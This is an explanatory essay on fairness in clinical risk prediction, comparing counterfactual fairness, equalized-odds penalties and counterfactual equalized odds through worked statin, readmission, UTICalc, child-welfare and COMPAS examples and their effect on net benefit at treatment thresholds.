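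Standard training methods optimize accuracy over the whole range of risks. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, propose training a model for net benefit at the chosen threshold instead. Net benefit jumps when a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so the usual training algorithms have no slope to follow. Gorgels and colleagues therefore replace net benefit with a smooth approximation.

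### A fair score at a 7.5% threshold

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women have the same background variables, and that the men have a 9% risk and the women a 5% risk. The best counterfactually fair score is the average, 7% for everyone. If the treatment threshold is between 7% and 9%, doctors using an ordinary model would treat the men and not the women, while doctors using the fair score would treat nobody.

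For every 1,000 men, treatment would have reached 90 who were going to have a heart attack or stroke and 910 who were not, for a net benefit of 90 − 910 × 0.081, or about 16 true positives. The men lose all of this benefit, while the women lose nothing because they should not have had the drug anyway. The average Brier score rises only from 0.0647 to 0.0651.

Sixteen net true positives amount to a net gain of fewer than 16 heart attacks and strokes prevented, because statins prevent only some of them. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, assumed that a moderate dose cuts the ten-year risk by 27.5%, whatever the patient's starting risk. On that assumption, treating the men would prevent about 25 heart attacks and strokes. The 7.5% threshold implies that the side effects are as bad as about 21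 heart attacks and strokes, so the net gain is equivalent to preventing about four.

Which patients the fair score harms depends on the treatment threshold and the size of each group. If the threshold is below 5% or above 9%, the fair score changes no decisions. At a threshold of 6%, doctors would treat everyone, and the women would take a drug that did them more harm than good. If men made up only 10% of the patients, the fair score would be 5.4%, and men would wrongly go untreated at any threshold between 5.4% and 9%.

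The analysis so far assumes that the recorded difference between men and women is real. The records would also show a 9% risk for men and 5% for women if both sexes had a 9% risk and doctors missed four ninths of the women's cases, or if both had a 5% risk and doctors overdiagnosed the men. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 men and per 1,000 women at the 7.5% threshold.

| True risk (men, women) | Ordinary scores of 9% and 5% | Fair score of 7% | Best possible decisions |
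|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, 5% | 16, 0 | 0, 0 | 16, 0 |
| 9%, 9% | 16, 0 | 0, 0 | 16, 16 |
| 5%, 5% | −27, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If doctors overdiagnosed the men, the fair score spares them pointless treatment. If doctors missed cases in women, the fair score has a smaller average squared error against the true risks than the ordinary scores but leads to worse care, because the women still go untreated and now the men do too. At a threshold of 6.5%, the fair score would instead lead to better care, because both sexes would be treated, for a net benefit of 27 each, while the ordinary model would leave the women untreated.

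### What group-fairness penalties do to calibration

The nearest clinical evidence on calibration comes from studies of group criteria such as equalized odds, not counterfactual fairness. The broadest is *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020). It used three datasets, covering 198,644 patients from Stanford, about 8.1 million from insurance claims and 26,170 from intensive care in Boston. The outcomes were death, long stays and readmission within 30 days. The study ran 25 experiments, each combining a dataset, an outcome and one of race, sex or age.

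In each one, they trained neural networks with a penalty for violating demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity (equal true-positive rates only). They measured each violation in two ways and tried ten penalty strengths. Without any penalty, the model for readmission at Stanford ranked patients of some races much better than others but was fairly well calibrated for all of them:

| Group | Readmission rate | AUROC | Average overestimate of risk |
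|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.7 points |
| Black | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.7 points |
| Hispanic | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.2 points |
| Other | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.6 points |
| White | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.2 points |

Stronger penalties for violating equalized odds and equal opportunity reduced the models' accuracy for every group, with few exceptions, rather than simply shifting accuracy from one group to another. They also generally worsened calibration within groups.

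Demographic-parity penalties had more varied effects. Sometimes they damaged calibration as much as the other penalties did, and sometimes they hardly changed it. At one penalty strength, the AUROC for readmission among Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69, though the test set contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients. Occasionally a penalty moved a model further from the fairness criterion it targeted. For example, the readmission model was further from equal opportunity under the strongest equal-opportunity penalty for sex than under no penalty (0.0069 against 0.0056 on the paper's measure). Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah acknowledge that adding penalties to the loss may exaggerate the trade-off, and that training under explicit constraints might lose less performance.

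Pfohl, Xu and colleagues then studied how such penalties affect treatment decisions. They used a large American insurance database to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of it and had never taken a statin. They measured net benefit at the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

As the equalized-odds penalty grew, AUROC fell steadily but modestly for every racial group. Calibration was the bigger problem, because strong penalties pulled predicted risks toward the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit fell clearly at both thresholds, generally more because of miscalibration than because of poorer ranking. Weak penalties did little harm and slightly improved calibration, because the unpenalized model had overestimated risk.

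Pfohl, Xu and colleagues recovered most of the lost net benefit by adjusting the thresholds for the miscalibration. But the error rates then differed between groups about as much as without the penalty, or more. They also tried training a separate model for each group, penalizing differences in accuracy, and optimizing for the worst-off group. With corrected thresholds, none of these methods gave any group more net benefit than one ordinary model trained on everyone.

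Their conclusion depends on the assumptions that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, that treatment is equally worthwhile for everyone at the same risk, and that there is enough capacity to treat everyone above the threshold. If a clinic has too few places, it has to raise the threshold for some patients. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests comparing the options by the net benefit to the whole population and to the group that benefits least. A single higher threshold, say 10%, would give the greatest total net benefit. Using 8% for the worst-off group and 12% for the others might give a smaller total but leave that group better off.

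### How far this evidence applies to counterfactual fairness

The dilemma over correcting thresholds also applies here. A hospital could recalibrate the 7% score separately by sex, which would return it to 9% for men and 5% for women. The men would then receive statins, but the whole counterfactual gap would return. Using different thresholds for the two sexes would keep the score fair but make the treatment decision depend on sex.

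Neither the size nor the pattern of the losses under the equalized-odds penalty carries over to counterfactual fairness. The penalty pulled predictions toward the average in every group, while the best counterfactually fair predictor moves each group's predictions toward the other's. Better prediction can also eliminate the loss of accuracy from equalized odds, but not the loss from counterfactual fairness when sex affects the outcome.

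Of the three group criteria, demographic parity is the closest to counterfactual fairness, since a counterfactually fair clinical model will usually come close to satisfying it. Demographic-parity penalties hardly affected calibration in some cases, such as readmission with sex as the attribute. The rates there were 5.7% for men and 4.5% for women, so giving both sexes the overall average would put the men's risk only 0.7 points too low and the women's 0.5 points too high. The statin example is much harder, because the difference is four points right around the threshold.

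Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah did not test counterfactual fairness, although Pfohl had led the Stanford experiment a year earlier. Counterfactual fairness assumes that one can manipulate a sensitive attribute within a well-defined causal model, and they call this assumption "particularly unrealistic" for complex data with many variables.

### Outcomes instead of error rates

Fairer error rates may not change patients' outcomes. Anderson and colleagues compared the 2018 version of UTICalc with the 2022 version, which replaced race with fever duration and previous urinary infections. The gap in true-positive rates between Black children and other children shrank from 44 to 14 percentage points.

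They then built a decision tree that follows each child through the possible choices and events: whether to use a catheter, the test result, whether to give antibiotics, and whether the infection resists the drug. Each path ends in a utility between 0 and 1. The average expected utility was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one. The difference in utility between the racial groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

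Many decisions would change in ways these averages do not show. Of 112 Black children, 27 would newly get a catheter and 7 would no longer get one. Of 180 other children, 8 would newly get a catheter and 35 would no longer get one.

The study is a useful warning against judging a model by its error rates alone, but it does not show that the revision made no difference to patients. Its measure of utility includes only money, not pain or kidney damage. An emergency visit costs $900, or $1,300 with a catheter, and a missed infection costs one more visit and $4 of antibiotics. The tree also uses each version's own predicted probabilities, so a version that underestimated Black children's risk would underestimate what they lose when doctors miss an infection. However, recalibrating the probabilities barely changed the average result. Finally, a difference that halves without reaching significance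 in 292 children may still be real. The gap in true-positive rates is no more precise, with a standard deviation of 34 points for the old version.

Anderson and colleagues prefer expected utility to net benefit because expected utility can represent preferences such as risk aversion. Neither version of UTICalc was designed to be counterfactually fair.

### Risk without treatment

The threshold rule also requires a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug to know the patient's risk without the drug, but hospital records show what happened to patients after doctors had treated many of them.

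Suppose insured and uninsured patients all have a 20% risk of some complication if untreated, and a drug lowers it to 5%. Doctors have given the drug to 80% of the insured and 20% of the uninsured, without regard to how ill they were. The recorded complication rate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%, among the insured, and 17% among the uninsured. A model trained on these records to predict risk from insurance status would predict a risk of 8% for insured patients. If doctors then gave the drug only to patients with a predicted risabove 10%, they would withhold it from insured patients, whose risk without it is 20%.

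Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, argue that such models should predict the outcome a person would have without treatment, written Y⁰. This outcome is also "counterfactual", because nobody observes it for people who got the treatment, but the imagined change is to the treatment, not to the patient's race or sex. The names of the related fairness criteria are easy to confuse. "Counterfactual equalized odds" concerns untreated outcomes, while "individual equalized counterfactual odds", the criterion in the Stanford experiment, concerns changes of race, sex or age.

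Untreated risk is much easier to estimate than a counterfactual patient. Researchers can assign many treatments at random, and they need only the average outcome among similar people, not two versions of the same person. Without a trial, they have to assume that treating one patient doesn't affect another's outcome, that every kind of patient sometimes goes untreated, and that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Then

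average of Y⁰ among patients with record x = average outcome among untreated patients with record x

The weakest assumption is that the records are complete, because doctors also react to how ill a patient looks. In the statin study, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by ending each patient's follow-up at the first statin prescription and giving more weight to similar patients they could still observe.

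Coston and colleagues tested the idea on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. The treatment was an investigation, and the outcome was another call about the family within six months. They trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another on only the calls that staff had not investigated. The first model looked better when compared with the recorded outcomes, but the second looked better when compared with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation.

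Later decisions by social workers supported the model of untreated risk. Staff investigated about half of the calls. At that rate, this model would have flagged 73% of the cases that ended with a child's removal from home, while the ordinary model would have missed nearly half of them.

### Fairness measured on untreated outcomes

Treatment can also make a fair model look unfair. Suppose that, in the example with insured and uninsured patients, a model perfectly identifies the 20% in each group who would have the complication without the drug. The drug prevents the complication in many of the insured patients the model flags, so they look like false positives in the records. The apparent false-positive rate is 13% for the insured and 4% for the uninsured.

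Adjusting such a model to equalize error rates on recorded outcomes can do damage. Coston and colleagues proved that equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on untreated outcomes only if the groups' treatment patterns balance in a way that we usually have no reason to expect. They then simulated two groups with the same untreated risk, one of which was treated more often. At first, people who would have the outcome without treatment had the same average score in both groups. A standard adjustment for equalized odds on the recorded outcomes lowered those people's scores in both groups, and lowered them more in the group treated less often.

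Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, illustrate the problem with a school that gives tutors to students at risk of failing. Among students who need a tutor, 60% of minority students and 40% of majority students get one at first. The school then starts assigning tutors using a predictor with equal error rates on recorded exam results. If tutoring always works, their numbers imply that the predictor identifies only 38% of the minority students in need but 52% of the majority students in need. Many minority students had passed only because they were tutored, and their passes count as evidence that they need no help.

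One remedy is counterfactual equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal true-positive and false-positive rates, measured against the outcome each person would have without treatment. The method randomly flips some of an existing model's yes-or-no predictions, with probabilities that depend on group. In a simulation, meeting this requirement exactly raised the share of wrong predictions from 24% to 34%.

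One analysis of the COMPAS data defined the treatment as being held in jail for more than three days and allowed differences in error rates of up to 5 points. The share of wrong predictions rose from 36% to 39%.

| | Black defendants, before | White defendants, before | Black defendants, after | White defendants, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

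The gap in false-positive rates narrowed mostly because the method raised more false alarms about white defendants. It flipped 23% of their low-risk scores at random, which would be hard to defend to a patient.

Low treatment thresholds cause another difficulty because they count a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. When Mishler and colleagues applied the method to child-welfare calls and counted a missed case as more than twice as bad as a false alarm, the method flagged every call. At the statin threshold, a missed case counts as about 12 times as bad. Mishler and colleagues recommend building fairness into the training of a new model in such situations, instead of flipping the predictions of an old one.

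Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, measured fairness, without trying to enforce it, on the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. They examined a COVID-19 model that a health system in the American Midwest had used to help decide which patients to transfer to special hospitals. They divided 3,519 patients into six groups by age (under 55, or 55 and older) and race (white, Black or other), because unfair treatment of a group such as older Black patients may not show up when age and race are analyzed separately.

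To estimate error rates without the transfer, the study used only patients who were not transferred and weighted them to also represent similar patients who were. For example, a patient with a 50% chance of transfer counted as two. The average difference in error rates between pairs of groups exceeded the study's tolerance of 10 percentage points. Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences by race within each age group.

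The smallest groups were too small for precise estimates. The health system used the model to find patients likely to need intensive care or a ventilator, or to die, but Wastvedt and colleagues evaluated it against readmissions and deaths within 30 days. Some of the differences may reflect this change of outcome.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A model can be fair in one of these senses and not in the other. Suppose half of all men and half of all women carry a genetic marker, and the sexes have the same mix of every other background variable. Without treatment, the risk of a disease is 40% for men with the marker and 20% for men without it. For women, the risks are 20% with the marker and 5% without it.

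A model that flags everyone with the marker is counterfactually fair with respect to sex, because changing a patient's sex would not change the marker. But it flags 67% of the men and 80% of the women who would get the disease without treatment, so it violates counterfactual equalized odds.

A model that perfectly predicted untreated outcomes would satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. It would flag 30% of men and 12.5% of women. If the men had been women, it would have flagged only 12.5% of them, so the prediction must change with sex for at least 17.5% of the men, which violates counterfactual fairness.

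Coston and colleagues argue that a prediction used to decide who gets help should not depend on what would have happened if the person's sensitive attribute had been different. They describe a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. If the prediction treated her as if she had always been a boy, she might not get a tutor, although the unfair treatment is why she needs one. The men in the statin example lose their treatment in the same way. The argument is convincing for causal paths that change a person's need, but weaker for those that change only the record.

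The two ideas are compatible, because counterfactual fairness does not specify which outcome a model should predict. A hospital could train a model on untreated outcomes, to keep past treatment from lowering the predictions, and then average each patient's prediction with the counterfactual patient's. But if the true untreated risks are 9% for men and 5% for women, the averaged score is still 7%, and the men don't get the drug.
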